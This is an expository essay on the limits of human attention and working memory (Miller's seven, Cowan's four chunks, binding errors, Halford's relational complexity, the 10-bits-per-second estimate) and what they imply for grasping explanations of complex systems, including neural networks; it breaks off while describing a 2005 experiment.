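# Limits of human attention and working memory, and which explanations of complex systems people can grasp

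## Attention, working memory and what it takes to grasp an explanation

People can attend to only a few things at once and keep only a few in mind while they think. Psychologists have measured both limits since at least the 1950s. The limits affect which explanations people can grasp, because understanding an explanation requires keeping its parts in mind and seeing how they relate. A listener who loses track of one part usually fails to understand the whole. A short account of why a kettle boils is easy to follow, but an account of an economy, a living cell or a large computer program may have far more parts than anyone can consider together. People then rely on summaries, written notes, trial and error, or somebody else's word.

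### What a person can keep ready

Attention is the selection of a small part of the available information for further processing. A driver looking for a street name picks out the signs and ignores the shopfronts. If a siren sounds, the driver notices it even if it is irrelevant to the search. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory and Attention*, calls attention controlled when a person's current goals direct it, as with the signs, and automatic when something else does, as with the siren. Some psychologists use the word for a limited supply of mental effort that different tasks must share, but that is a theory about why people are limited and is better kept separate from the fact of selection.

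Working memory is the small store of information a person keeps ready for use while thinking. For example, someone adding 47 and 38 without paper has to remember both numbers while adding the units to get 15, then remember the 5 and the carried 1 while adding the tens. Finley (2025), in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, says an item lasts about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses it, and describes the store's capacity as the major bottleneck of human cognition. Well-known estimates of that capacity range from about four to seven items.

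Long-term memory is the large, lasting store of knowledge from which working memory draws. It holds facts such as 7 and 8 making 15, the way home, and the skill of riding a bicycle. Finley treats its capacity as essentially unlimited, because nobody lives long enough to fill it. People therefore rarely run out of room to store knowledge, but they can use only a little of it at once. Some researchers doubt that there are two separate stores, and regard working memory as the active part of long-term memory. Working memory is still limited on their view, because only a little of long-term memory can be active at a time.

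Researchers still dispute why the limit exists, and two of the proposals bear directly on explanations. One is that storing and processing draw on the same limited resource, so a person busy reasoning about one part of a machine has less left for keeping the other parts in mind. Oberauer finds considerable evidence that the two do compete. But he also notes that the interference from a memory load on another task often shrinks within a few seconds, which is odd if storage needs the resource continuously. The rival proposal is that the limit applies to relations between items. Goecke, Schmitz and Wilhelm (2021), in *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability*, analysed the responses of 115 people to quick, simple tasks that required them to keep two, four or six relations in mind, such as which response goes with which symbol. People generally processed information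 less efficiently as the number of relations increased. If the limit does apply to relations, explanations are especially demanding because they consist largely of relations.

### Chunks and automatic processes

A chunk is several pieces of information that a person has learned to treat as one item. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, gives the example AWOLNASAMIA, a string of eleven letters that many American readers can see as three familiar acronyms (AWOL, NASA, MIA). Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016), in *What's in a Name?*, use the binary digits 0000011110010011, which make 1939 in decimal. Someone who knows that the Second World War started that year can store all sixteen digits as one item. In their account of learned chunks, working memory then holds only a pointer, a cue the person uses to retrieve the rest from long-term memory.

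Chunks therefore depend on what a person knows. The binary digits form fewer chunks only for someone who can convert binary numbers, so whether an explanation is small enough to keep in mind depends on who is reading it. Gobet and colleagues also warn that psychologists use the word "chunk" for two different things. Recoding the digits is deliberate chunking, and the person who did it can describe it. Chess players acquire their chunks automatically, over years of looking at positions, and researchers have to infer them from indirect signs such as eye movements.

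That lack of access is typical of automatic processes, which are mental processes that run without deliberate attention and whose steps people cannot report. Cycling and typing are the usual examples. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, lists several features that psychologists mean when they call a process automatic: it runs without control, without awareness, with little attention, or fast. These features need not occur together, and Moors advises writers to specify which they mean. Little attention and no awareness are the important ones for explanation, because people cannot explain steps they were never aware of.

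A classic experiment in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) shows the change taking place. Four volunteers memorized four consonants and then saw twenty displays in quick succession, each showing two consonants for a fifth of a second. They had to report whether any of the four had appeared. The target letters always came from one half of the alphabet and the irrelevant letters from the other. Over 1,500 trials, the share of target letters they caught rose from just over 50% to about 90%. They reported rehearsing the four letters with effort for roughly the first 600 trials, then gradually stopped noticing any rehearsal. When the experimenters swapped the two halves of the alphabet, performance dropped below the level of complete beginners, and the volunteers needed about 2,100 trials to regain the accuracy that had first taken them about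 900. The sample was small, and the volunteers' reports alone could not show whether they had stopped rehearsing or had only stopped noticing it. But the slow relearning is hard to explain if they were using a strategy they could drop at will.

### What a causal explanation contains

Giving a causal explanation means naming the parts of a system and stating how changing one changes another. There are other kinds of explanation, such as those in mathematics, but people usually want a causal one when they ask how a machine works or why it failed.

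Woodward (2000) defines an intervention on a variable *X* as a process that changes *X* so that any change in a second variable *Y* comes entirely from the change in *X*. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) call a model causal if it distinguishes acting on something from observing it. In their example, students who spend the least time on their problem sets tend to get the highest grades. A teacher who sees a student finish quickly may reasonably predict a good grade, but ordering a struggling student to finish quickly would not necessarily raise that student's grade, since aptitude may account for both the speed and the grade. In the usual notation, P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of grade *y* when one observes working time *x*. A causal explanation has to give the right value for P(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* when somebody sets the working time to *x*.

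Many causal explanations go further and describe a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, such an explanation covers the system's parts, how they are organised, and the steps by which they together produce the effect. A clinical trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how.

Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation of a mechanism needs. Some hold that an ideal description would include every relevant detail. Carl Craver judged a celebrated model of the nerve impulse to be only a sketch by that standard, because it gave a role to the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane without specifying the molecules responsible. His critics reply that leaving detail out can make an explanation better, or at least no worse. If completeness is the ideal, nearly every good explanation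 of a complicated thing is too big for working memory, and what people keep in mind is a poor substitute. If the critics are right, a short explanation can be fully satisfactory, provided that it leaves out the right things.

In daily life people usually explain events in terms of a few coarse parts. Lange and Kording give the example of a vase that falls and shatters. One can describe kinetic energy, local stress and cracks spreading through countless molecules, or one can say that the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. Both accounts are true, but the second has only two or three parts. People also switch between levels as needed. Someone planning a route thinks of a bicycle as a vehicle, but thinks about links and sprockets when the chain breaks. Lange and Kording argue that attending to a few coarse parts suits the world people live in, where most objects sit still most of the time and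 few of them interact at once.

### Four things called understanding

The gears of a bicycle are simple enough to show four quite different conditions that all go by the name of understanding. A chain runs from a toothed ring at the pedals to one of several toothed sprockets on the rear wheel, and

wheel turns per pedal turn = teeth on the ring ÷ teeth on the sprocket.

With 48 teeth in front and 24 behind, the rear wheel turns twice for each turn of the pedals. With 12 behind, it turns four times. The bicycle then travels twice as far per turn of the pedals, and the rider has to push about twice as hard to get the same force at the wheel.

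A rider who has all of this in mind at once is *holding* the explanation. Ring, sprocket, wheel and the relation between them are present together, and the rider can answer a question that nobody has put before, such as what a smaller ring in front would do, by running the change through in thought. To grasp an explanation is to hold its parts and their relations in mind together, directly or as chunks. Philosophers who write about understanding often have something like this in view. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, reports the view that understanding consists in seeing how pieces of information hang together, and Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, insists that possessing a correct explanation is not enough, because one must also grasp it. (Strevens analyses grasp in his own way, as an ability to recognise things.)

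Changing gear involves more parts. The lever winds in a set length of cable, which pulls a hinged arm against a spring. The arm moves two small guide wheels sideways, and the chain, now running at an angle, climbs onto the next sprocket. There are also screws that limit the arm's travel and an adjuster for the cable. A beginner with a manual can follow this explanation by checking one step at a time against the diagram, without ever having the whole in mind. Finley calls such aids external memory. They save the reader from having to remember the steps, but they do not seem to increase how much the reader can take in at once. Oberauer describes an experiment by Tsubomi and colleagues on coloured patches, in which a brain signal that tracks the number of objects in mind levelled off at about three, whether the patches were still on the screen or had gone. A person can therefore check every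 line of a long explanation and still have no sense of why the mechanism behaves as it does.

Most cyclists do neither. They know that one lever makes hills easier, and they press it before the climb. This is *using* an explanation, or the small piece of one that a task requires, to predict what the system will do or to change it. The rider's knowledge is causal, because the rider knows what pressing the lever does and not merely what tends to accompany it. *The Unity of Understanding (2017)* treats practical understanding as a phenomenon in its own right, familiar to anyone who has given up on assembling something and admitted to not understanding how it goes together. Such knowledge is weaker when conditions change. If the chain starts to skip, a rider who knows only the lever won't know what to adjust.

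That rider goes to a mechanic, who says that the sprocket has worn down. The rider believes this and pays for a new one. This is *trusting*, which means accepting an explanation because of its source. The belief may be true and well founded, and people hold most of their scientific beliefs this way. But how good the belief is depends on the mechanic and on the rider's reasons for choosing that mechanic. To trust the explanation, the rider only needs to be able to repeat it.

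Someone can have any of these without the rest. An apprentice may follow the whole manual and still fail to fix the bicycle, while an experienced mechanic may fix it by feel and be unable to say how. A person can also hold a false explanation as comfortably as a faithful one, meaning one that matches what the system does and how it does it. There is some evidence that this comfort is misleading. *Causal Explanation*, by Lombrozo and Vasilyeva, describes an experiment in which people diagnosed patients on an imaginary planet, where either one disease or a pair of diseases could account for two symptoms. A substantial proportion chose the single disease even when the figures they had seen made the pair more likely, though they stopped doing so once the experimenter told them outright that the pair was likelier. The feeling of having grasped a simple explanation is therefore weak evidence that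 the explanation is correct.

### Systems with billions of parts

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word, through a very long series of simple calculations. It has many small units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple rule to the total. The result, called the unit's activation, passes to later units. The weights come from training rather than from a programmer. A computer starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody has written down what any of them is for. Interpretability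 research tries to work out how a network gets from input to output. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to explain how a network's internal parts cause its behaviour, often after grouping those parts into larger units called features and circuits.

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) distinguishes an explanation, which is an account of the mechanism that led to an output, from an interpretation, which is what the output means to the person who must act on it. When a car's engine light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. By these definitions, researchers in mechanistic interpretability are looking for explanations.

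Unlike a brain, a neural network is fully open to inspection. Anyone with access to the program can read every weight and activation, and can change any of them easily and exactly. The network is hard to grasp because it does so many calculations. A typical language model with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications to produce one short piece of text. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years to follow them, and could still keep only a small part of the calculation in mind at any moment.

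If people can hold only a small, fixed number of parts in mind, they can still use and trust a system with billions of interacting parts, as the cyclist does. But they can hold the system in mind only if it also has a coarser description that is faithful to what it does and has few enough parts. The bicycle and the falling vase both have one. Lange and Kording expect such descriptions because interactions in the everyday world are mostly few and local. That reason may not apply to neural networks. Training rewards a network for its outputs, and nothing in the basic procedure requires the interactions that produce them to be few or local.

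## How much people can attend to and hold in mind at once

A coarse description of a complicated system helps only if it is small enough to keep in mind. Psychologists have measured this limit in several ways, and the best-known results are seven items, four chunks and 10 bits per second. These figures are compatible because they measure different things.

### From seven items to four chunks

The number seven comes from the psychologist George Miller's paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which compared two sets of experiments. One set tested how finely people can judge a single quality, such as the pitch of a tone. Pollack played tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second and asked listeners to identify each by a number. Listeners never confused the tones when there were only two or three, made few mistakes with four, and made many with five or more.

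Miller stated such results in bits. One bit of information distinguishes two equally likely alternatives, and each further bit doubles that number, so *n* bits distinguish 2ⁿ alternatives. However many tones Pollack used, the listeners' answers carried at most about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six tones apart. Other researchers had found 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for saltiness and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line. Judging pitch and loudness together gave 3.1 bits, more than either alone but less than the 4.8 bits that the separate figures add up to.

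The other experiments measured the memory span, which is the longest list a person can repeat in order straight after hearing or seeing it. For digits the span was about seven. Miller suspected that the resemblance between the two sevens was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", and he was right to be wary, because the memory span varies a great deal with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* (Uittenhove and Vergauwe, 2019) cites average spans of 7.7 for digits, 6.35 for letters, 5.5 for words and 3.4 for nonsense syllables. Spans are generally smaller for visual material than for verbal material, and they also vary with the type of image. The span is between four and five for colours and between one and two for shaded cubes.

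In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan proposed that the underlying limit is about four chunks. People reach seven digits partly because they rehearse, silently repeating the list to themselves, and partly because they group digits into familiar chunks. Experimenters can block rehearsal by having people say an irrelevant word over and over while the list appears. They can control grouping by using material with no familiar combinations, or by teaching people certain combinations beforehand so that the experimenters know how many chunks a list contains.

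*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) describes two studies by Chen and Cowan that used word pairs people had been taught. When people could not rehearse, they recalled about three chunks, regardless of the list's length or whether each chunk was one word or two. The number of words mattered instead when people could rehearse and had to recall the exact order, and they did about as well with eight single words as with four pairs. Rehearsal therefore seems to have its own limit, probably because saying each word takes time.

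For someone reading an unfamiliar explanation, Cowan's estimate of three or four items is probably a better guide than Miller's seven to how much they can hold in mind. A newcomer has few ready-made chunks and can't easily repeat the parts silently while thinking about them. Neither estimate indicates how complicated each part can be.

### Why the limit might exist

According to one account, memory has a fixed number of slots, each of which stores one object. Corbett, Tangen and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory*, give the usual estimate for visual objects as three or four. They also note the main difficulty with this account: people remember simple objects better than detailed ones. If a slot could hold one object of any kind, shaded cubes should be no harder to remember than patches of colour.

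A rival theory is that people divide a limited resource among the objects they are trying to remember. Complex objects need a larger share, so people can remember fewer of them. Each added object leaves less of the resource for the others, which makes memory for all of them vaguer but doesn't necessarily push any out. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* reports growing agreement that this resource is attention, though researchers still disagree about how to define and measure it. The psychologist Alan Baddeley, for one, attributes the limit to several specialised stores instead.

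Other researchers think the limit comes from what happens to items after they enter working memory. Items may fade unless the person refreshes them (decay), or they may disrupt one another (interference). Finley allows for both. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan spell out a distinctive prediction of the interference account, that six colours should be harder to remember than three colours and three shapes if similar items disrupt each other most.

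Another theory is that the limit is one of time, and that people may be able to hold as many items as they can mentally run through in about a quarter of a second. In a classic task by Saul Sternberg, people memorized a short list and then said whether a given item had been on it. Each extra item on the list slowed their answers by about 40 milliseconds, as though they were running through the list in their heads. Cavanagh later compared these search times with memory spans for seven materials. Digits took 33.4 milliseconds each and had a span of 7.7, and multiplying the two gives 257 milliseconds. Nonsense syllables took 73 milliseconds each and had a span of 3.4, which gives 248 milliseconds.

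This idea has not held up well. A more recent survey of the evidence found nearly equal search times for digits, letters and words (36, 38 and 36 milliseconds), even though memory spans for them differ. Uittenhove and Vergauwe then measured search speed and span in the same people, using three verbal and three visual or spatial materials. They found no evidence of a single law covering both domains, but they could not draw a firm conclusion because some search times were puzzling.

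These accounts have different consequences for readers of explanations. If working memory has a fixed number of slots, a reader given too many parts will lose some of them entirely. If it is a resource divided among items, the reader will remember all the parts, but only roughly. If the main problem is interference, an explanation with similar parts will be harder to follow than one of the same length with distinct parts.

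### Remembering the words but not their places

*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) examines the idea that the limit on working memory applies to relations rather than to the items themselves. On this view, people have little trouble remembering which items they have just encountered, but they forget the bindings, the temporary links between one item and another or between an item and its place.

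Oberauer tested this in two experiments, each with 20 students who attended three one-hour sessions. A screen showed a row of two, four, six or eight empty frames, which were filled with words from left to right, one per second. One second after the last word, a question mark appeared in one of the frames, and the student had to pick the word that had been there. The choices included the correct word and, depending on the trial, other words from the same list, new words, or both. Picking another word from the list was a binding error, because the student remembered the word but not its place. Picking a new word was an item error.

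The two experiments differed in how often students had already seen the words that were not on the current list. One drew on 1,198 German nouns, so students had rarely seen such a word earlier in the experiment. The other reused the same 16 words, so students had to distinguish the words on the current list from words they had seen moments earlier.

In both experiments, students made more errors on longer lists, and almost all of the increase came from choosing the wrong word from the right list. With the large set of nouns, they hardly ever chose a word that wasn't on the list. With the 16 repeated words, they did so somewhat more often, but still far less often than they mixed up the positions of words on the list.

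To separate the two kinds of memory, Oberauer used a model that treats each answer as the outcome of two steps. With probability *P_b* the student remembers which word was in the frame and answers correctly. Otherwise, with probability *P_i*, the student at least remembers which words were on the list and guesses among those. Failing that, the student guesses among all the choices. If *L* of the *R* choices come from the list, then

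P(correct) = *P_b* + (1 − *P_b*) × [*P_i* ÷ *L* + (1 − *P_i*) ÷ *R*].

Suppose a student remembers every word on an eight-word list but the positions of only half of them. The student is asked which word was in a given position and sees eight choices, four of them from the list. The student will know the answer half the time and otherwise guess among the four list words, and so will be right 0.5 + 0.5 × ¼ = 62.5% of the time.

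When Oberauer fitted the model to the students' answers, *P_b* clearly fell as lists grew longer. *P_i* may have fallen slightly, but the data were also compatible with no change. In a second model, where memories vary in strength rather than being present or absent, bindings again weakened as lists grew longer, while memory for the words themselves grew slightly stronger. The result for bindings is more credible because it holds under two such different assumptions.

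The distinction also affects how psychologists calculate capacity. A common estimate of the number of items remembered is

*K* = *N* × (P(correct) − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*),

where *N* is the length of the list and *g* is the chance of guessing correctly. For the imaginary student, who remembers four places out of eight, a researcher who assumes blind guessing among all eight choices sets *g* at ⅛ and gets a capacity of about 4.6. If the researcher then offers twelve choices, including all eight words from the list, the same method gives about 4.2, although the student's memory is the same. Setting *g* to one divided by the number of list words on offer gives exactly 4 both times. The real data behaved similarly: estimates agreed better across tests when Oberauer assumed that students who had lost a binding still knew which words were on the list.

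Some caution is warranted because many other tests show people losing items as well as bindings. In one, people see several colours and then reproduce one of them on a continuous scale. A good share of their errors bear no relation to any colour they saw, and that share grows with the number of colours, as expected if some colours were never stored in a slot. Oberauer replies that people can tell only about eight kinds of colour apart, so after seeing most of them they have hardly any unseen colours left to rule out. That is plausible, but the two experiments with words do not test it. Long-term memory may also have helped the students recognise the words. Oberauer accepts this possibility but argues that it makes no practical difference, because memory for the words stayed high for lists of up to eight, whatever the reason.

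The finding fits the evidence from Goecke and colleagues that people process information less efficiently as the number of relations grows. It also describes a familiar failure of understanding. After reading about a machine, a person may recognise the name of every part and still mix up which part drives which. Recognising the parts may even make the explanation feel more complete than it is. The psychologist Graeme Halford has studied a closely related question, how many causes people can reason about together.

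### Following several objects and making two decisions

Attention is limited even when there is little to memorize. In a task that Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm introduced in 1988, a person sees several identical shapes on a screen. A few flash to mark them as targets, then all the shapes move at random for several seconds, and the person has to say which were the targets. Since the shapes look the same, the person can only succeed by following all the targets continuously. People can usually follow about four.

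George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri reported in 2007 that people could follow as many as eight objects if the objects moved slowly enough, but only one if they moved very fast. A resource that fast objects use up more quickly explains this more easily than a fixed number of slots does.

Making two decisions at once is harder. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and presses a key to report whether it is high or low. Soon afterwards a letter appears, and the person identifies it by pressing a key with the other hand. People respond to the letter promptly if it comes well after the tone. The closer together the two come, the longer people take to respond to the letter, as though they could not make the second decision until they had made the first. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Practice can shorten it considerably, which fits Shiffrin and Schneider's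 findings about tasks becoming automatic.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) take the delay as evidence that the central part of thinking deals strictly with one thing at a time. They draw parallels with people at a party, who follow one conversation even though hearing all of them would be useful, and with chess grandmasters, who examine lines of play one after another even though they would gain a great deal from examining several at once. Readers presumably treat an explanation with branching causes the same way, following one branch and relying on memory for the others.

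### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister also estimate that people process information at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task, while their senses gather about a billion bits per second. *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, in Caltech Magazine, reports that Zheng collected the figures from about a century of published work rather than from new experiments.

The method is to ask how uncertain an observer would be about what a person will do in the next second, and how much of that uncertainty matters to the task. If each possible action *a* has probability *p*(*a*), the total uncertainty in bits is the entropy

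*H*(*A*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*).

The information rate is *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *C*), where *C* is the context (the task and everything the person has done so far) and *H*(*A* | *C*) is the uncertainty about *A* that remains once the observer knows *C*. If the person performs perfectly, *H*(*A* | *C*) is zero and the rate is *H*(*A*).

Typing shows how this works. An expert who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute types two words, or about ten characters, per second. If every key on a 32-key keyboard were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 5 bits and the typist would reach 50 bits per second. But English is very predictable. After "the next let", few readers need to see the "ter". Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries only about 1 bit per character, and so

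2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

The predictability seems to help typists, because they slow down sharply when typing random letters. How hard they strike a key does not count, since it doesn't change the text. An expert also types far faster than the typical person. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish analysis of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words per minute, or a little over 4 bits per second by the same arithmetic.

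Zheng and Meister's other estimates include the following.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes (record holder) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a flashing light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English (expert) | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded (record holder) | 11.8 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards (record holder) | 17.7 |
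| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The range is about tenfold, so "10 bits per second" is a rough summary. The spread comes partly from what researchers choose to count. For speech, counting sounds gives 39 bits per second, while *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives about 13 based on words. Still, a tenfold range is small compared with the gap that Zheng and Meister want to explain.

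Zheng and Meister's figure for the senses starts from the eye. One cone, a light-sensitive cell for daylight vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about 6 million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion. Dividing a rounded 1 billion by the 10 bits per second for behaviour gives a ratio of 100 million to one. But the ratio depends heavily on where one measures. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, since the retina has already compressed the signal. *The restless brain* gives 1 million for the optic nerve and 10,000 for the information that reaches the input layer of the visual cortex. Measured there, the ratio would still be about a thousand to one. The two figures also count different things, since the figure for the eye includes every difference in light that the cells can signal, while the figure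 for behaviour includes only differences that matter to one task.

### Objections to the estimate

Zheng and Meister use the Rubik's cube to argue that thought itself is slow, not just fingers and tongues. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder inspected one for about 5.5 seconds before putting on a blindfold. That is 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, with hardly any movement. Storing the arrangement doesn't seem to be what took the time, because competitors who memorize a deck of cards take in information at a similar rate, even though they have to retain it for five minutes instead of a few seconds.

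The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raised a more serious objection in a published comment. They argued that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system (as reported in Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). Keeping one's balance after a stumble, for example, takes many rapid, unconscious corrections. Sauerbrei told the New York Times that including such corrections would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

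Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, quantified the objection by calculating that describing the posture of 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, ten times a second takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. That calculation treats every posture as equally likely and independent of the one before. Real bodies move smoothly, with joints that work together, so the true figure for those 14 groups must be lower. Treating every key on a keyboard as equally likely overestimates the information in typing in the same way. The general point still holds, however, because ten positions per joint is very coarse and people clearly control their bodies in more detail than they can consciously choose.

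Researchers also disagree about how much of a scene people experience. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) cites experiments in which people retained much more of a scene than they could report. The philosopher Ned Block uses such findings to argue that people experience more than working memory can hold. Zheng and Meister think the impression of a richly detailed scene is largely an illusion. In their account, people see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, but assume the rest is just as sharp because whatever they look at becomes sharp. Both views could be partly right. The dispute matters less for explanation, because people can reason about a detail only if they have access to it.

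Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the estimate as a measure of how fast people make choices that affect a task, and asks what it leaves out. Someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube makes a single choice, while trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism handle the rest. Similarly, in conversation, a few words can produce a rich understanding between people who share a language and a history. Jiang also notes that all the existing measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so whether people form plans or meanings faster than they can express them is still an open question. Xie and Alanwar apply the figure only to language, reading and deliberate choice.

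So the estimate measures how quickly a person can take in new distinctions and act on them. It does not measure how much the person knows, how many parts of an explanation they can keep in mind, or how much a well-chosen word can bring back from long-term memory. A slow rate limits understanding less than working memory does, because a reader can make up for it by taking more time. At 10 bits per second, a person can read a long book over several days and store much of it, but extra days of reading do not increase the number of new relations they can hold in mind at once.

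### Differences between people and the effect of training

Working memory capacity differs from person to person, usually within a narrow range. Finley cites Cowan's estimate of four chunks, plus or minus one. Young adults hold about four, and children and older people hold fewer, according to *Theta-alpha cross-frequency synchronization facilitates working memory control*. Children improve partly because they learn more, so more of the material is familiar to them. But *Developmental Abilities to Form Chunks in Immediate Memory and Its Non-Relationship to Span Development* describes research in which capacity still grew with age when the experimenter controlled for chunking.

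People who score slightly higher on tests of working memory tend to do much better at reasoning, learning and understanding language. Oberauer's explanation is that all of these abilities depend on building new structures out of temporary bindings. The correlation alone cannot establish that, but it gave researchers reason to hope that exercising working memory would improve people's reasoning.

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that volunteers who practised a demanding memory task for between 8 and 19 days improved on a test of reasoning. Many similar studies followed, with mixed results. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled the results of 87 publications. People who had trained did better on other tests of working memory immediately afterwards. But when the comparison group had also done some kind of training, they found no convincing evidence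 that training improved reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic. The comparison group matters because people who expect to improve, or who have become used to taking tests, often score higher.

Learning a subject has a clearer effect than memory training. Corbett and colleagues showed 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 novices a print for 30 seconds, then asked them to find another print of the same finger among ten. The examiners succeeded 76% of the time and the novices 41%. In other fields, such as chess and medicine, researchers have found that experts' better memory does not extend beyond their subject, which suggests they have learned to make better use of an ordinary working memory.

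## How many interacting causes people can reason about, and how chunking and notes help

Causes often work in combination. Fertiliser may help a plant only if the plant gets enough water, and a drug may be safe only for people who don't take a certain other drug. Reasoning about such cases means considering the causes together, which is harder than remembering a list of them. Graeme Halford and his colleagues estimate that people can combine up to about four variables in this way.

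### Relations among two, three and four variables

Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (1998), measure the difficulty of a mental step by its relational complexity, the number of interacting variables a person must consider together. In one of their examples, a diner chooses a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money the diner has, the relation has two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more to a diner with plenty of money, the relation has three. If hunger also makes the diner extravagant, unless the diner is really poor, the relation has four. The restaurant is one of the variables, so a relation among four variables has three causes and one effect.

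Arithmetic provides clearer examples. "Bigger than" relates two things. Velocity, distance and time form a three-variable relation, because any two determine the third. A proportion such as 4/8 = 12/24 relates four numbers, and you can work out any one from the other three.

The count applies to a single step, not the whole task. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but each only adds one to the running total, so the task is long but not complex. Halford and colleagues therefore rate a task by its hardest step, assuming the person uses the least demanding strategy available.

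A relation among four variables is much harder to represent than two separate relations between two variables each. If each variable can take ten values, a relation between two variables covers 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of values, so two separate relations cover 200. A relation among four variables covers 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. It also links six pairs of variables, while the two separate relations link two.

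Halford and colleagues put the adult limit at about four variables, partly because research suggests working memory holds about four chunks, and each variable takes up at least one. They call it a soft limit because estimates vary between studies. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two variables and most five-year-olds can relate three.

To find how many variables a problem really requires, Halford and colleagues test whether a person can split a relation into smaller ones and recombine them without gaining or losing any facts. If so, only the smaller ones count. For example, suppose that John plays tennis at the school, John plays soccer at the park, and Mark plays soccer at the park. These facts seem to relate three variables (person, game and place), but two lists preserve them completely, one of who plays which game and one of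 where people play each game. If Mark also plays soccer at the school, the two lists are no longer enough, because recombining them would wrongly imply that John plays soccer at the school too.

### Adding a fourth cause

Causes that interact fail this test. Imagine a grower who weighs the tomatoes from plants with and without fertiliser, in four situations.

| Situation | Without fertiliser | With fertiliser | Gain |
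|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, dry | 3 kg | 4 kg | 1 kg |
| Outdoors, watered | 4 kg | 8 kg | 4 kg |
| Greenhouse, dry | 3 kg | 7 kg | 4 kg |
| Greenhouse, watered | 4 kg | 5 kg | 1 kg |

Watering raises the gain from fertiliser outdoors, from 1 kg to 4 kg, but reduces it in the greenhouse, from 4 kg to 1 kg. Statisticians call this a three-way interaction because the way two causes combine depends on a third.

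The grower might try to simplify the problem by considering only two causes at a time. Averaged over the two locations, fertiliser adds 2.5 kg whether plants are dry or watered, so watering seems not to affect how well the fertiliser works. Averaged over watering, the gain is 2.5 kg in both locations, so location seems not to affect it either. The grower would conclude that fertiliser adds 2.5 kg everywhere, which is the correct average but not the actual gain in any of the four situations.

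Now suppose there is also a new variety of tomato, for which the gains are reversed.

| Gain from fertiliser | Outdoors, dry | Outdoors, watered | Greenhouse, dry | Greenhouse, watered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old variety | 1 kg | 4 kg | 4 kg | 1 kg |
| New variety | 4 kg | 1 kg | 1 kg | 4 kg |
| Average of both | 2.5 kg | 2.5 kg | 2.5 kg | 2.5 kg |

This is a four-way interaction, which Crump's *More complicated designs* describes as a three-way pattern that changes with a fourth variable. A grower who planted both varieties together and recorded only the averages would find no interaction of any kind, however carefully they studied the other three causes.

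The extra benefit that watered plants get from fertiliser, compared with dry ones, is greater outdoors than in the greenhouse, and this difference is greater for the old variety than for the new. Most readers will struggle to picture this interaction, even with the numbers in front of them. The example is deliberately extreme. When interactions are milder, considering fewer causes gives a roughly right answer in most situations.

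### The 2005 experiment

In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues gave people sets of bar graphs, each with an incomplete verbal description of the interaction it showed. The participants were 30 academics who were used to interpreting such data, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study. They had to complete the sentences to match the graphs. The researchers timed them and asked after each problem how confident they were. The interactions ranged from two-way to five-way, and the variables were fictitious, so the academics could not rely on familiar chunks.

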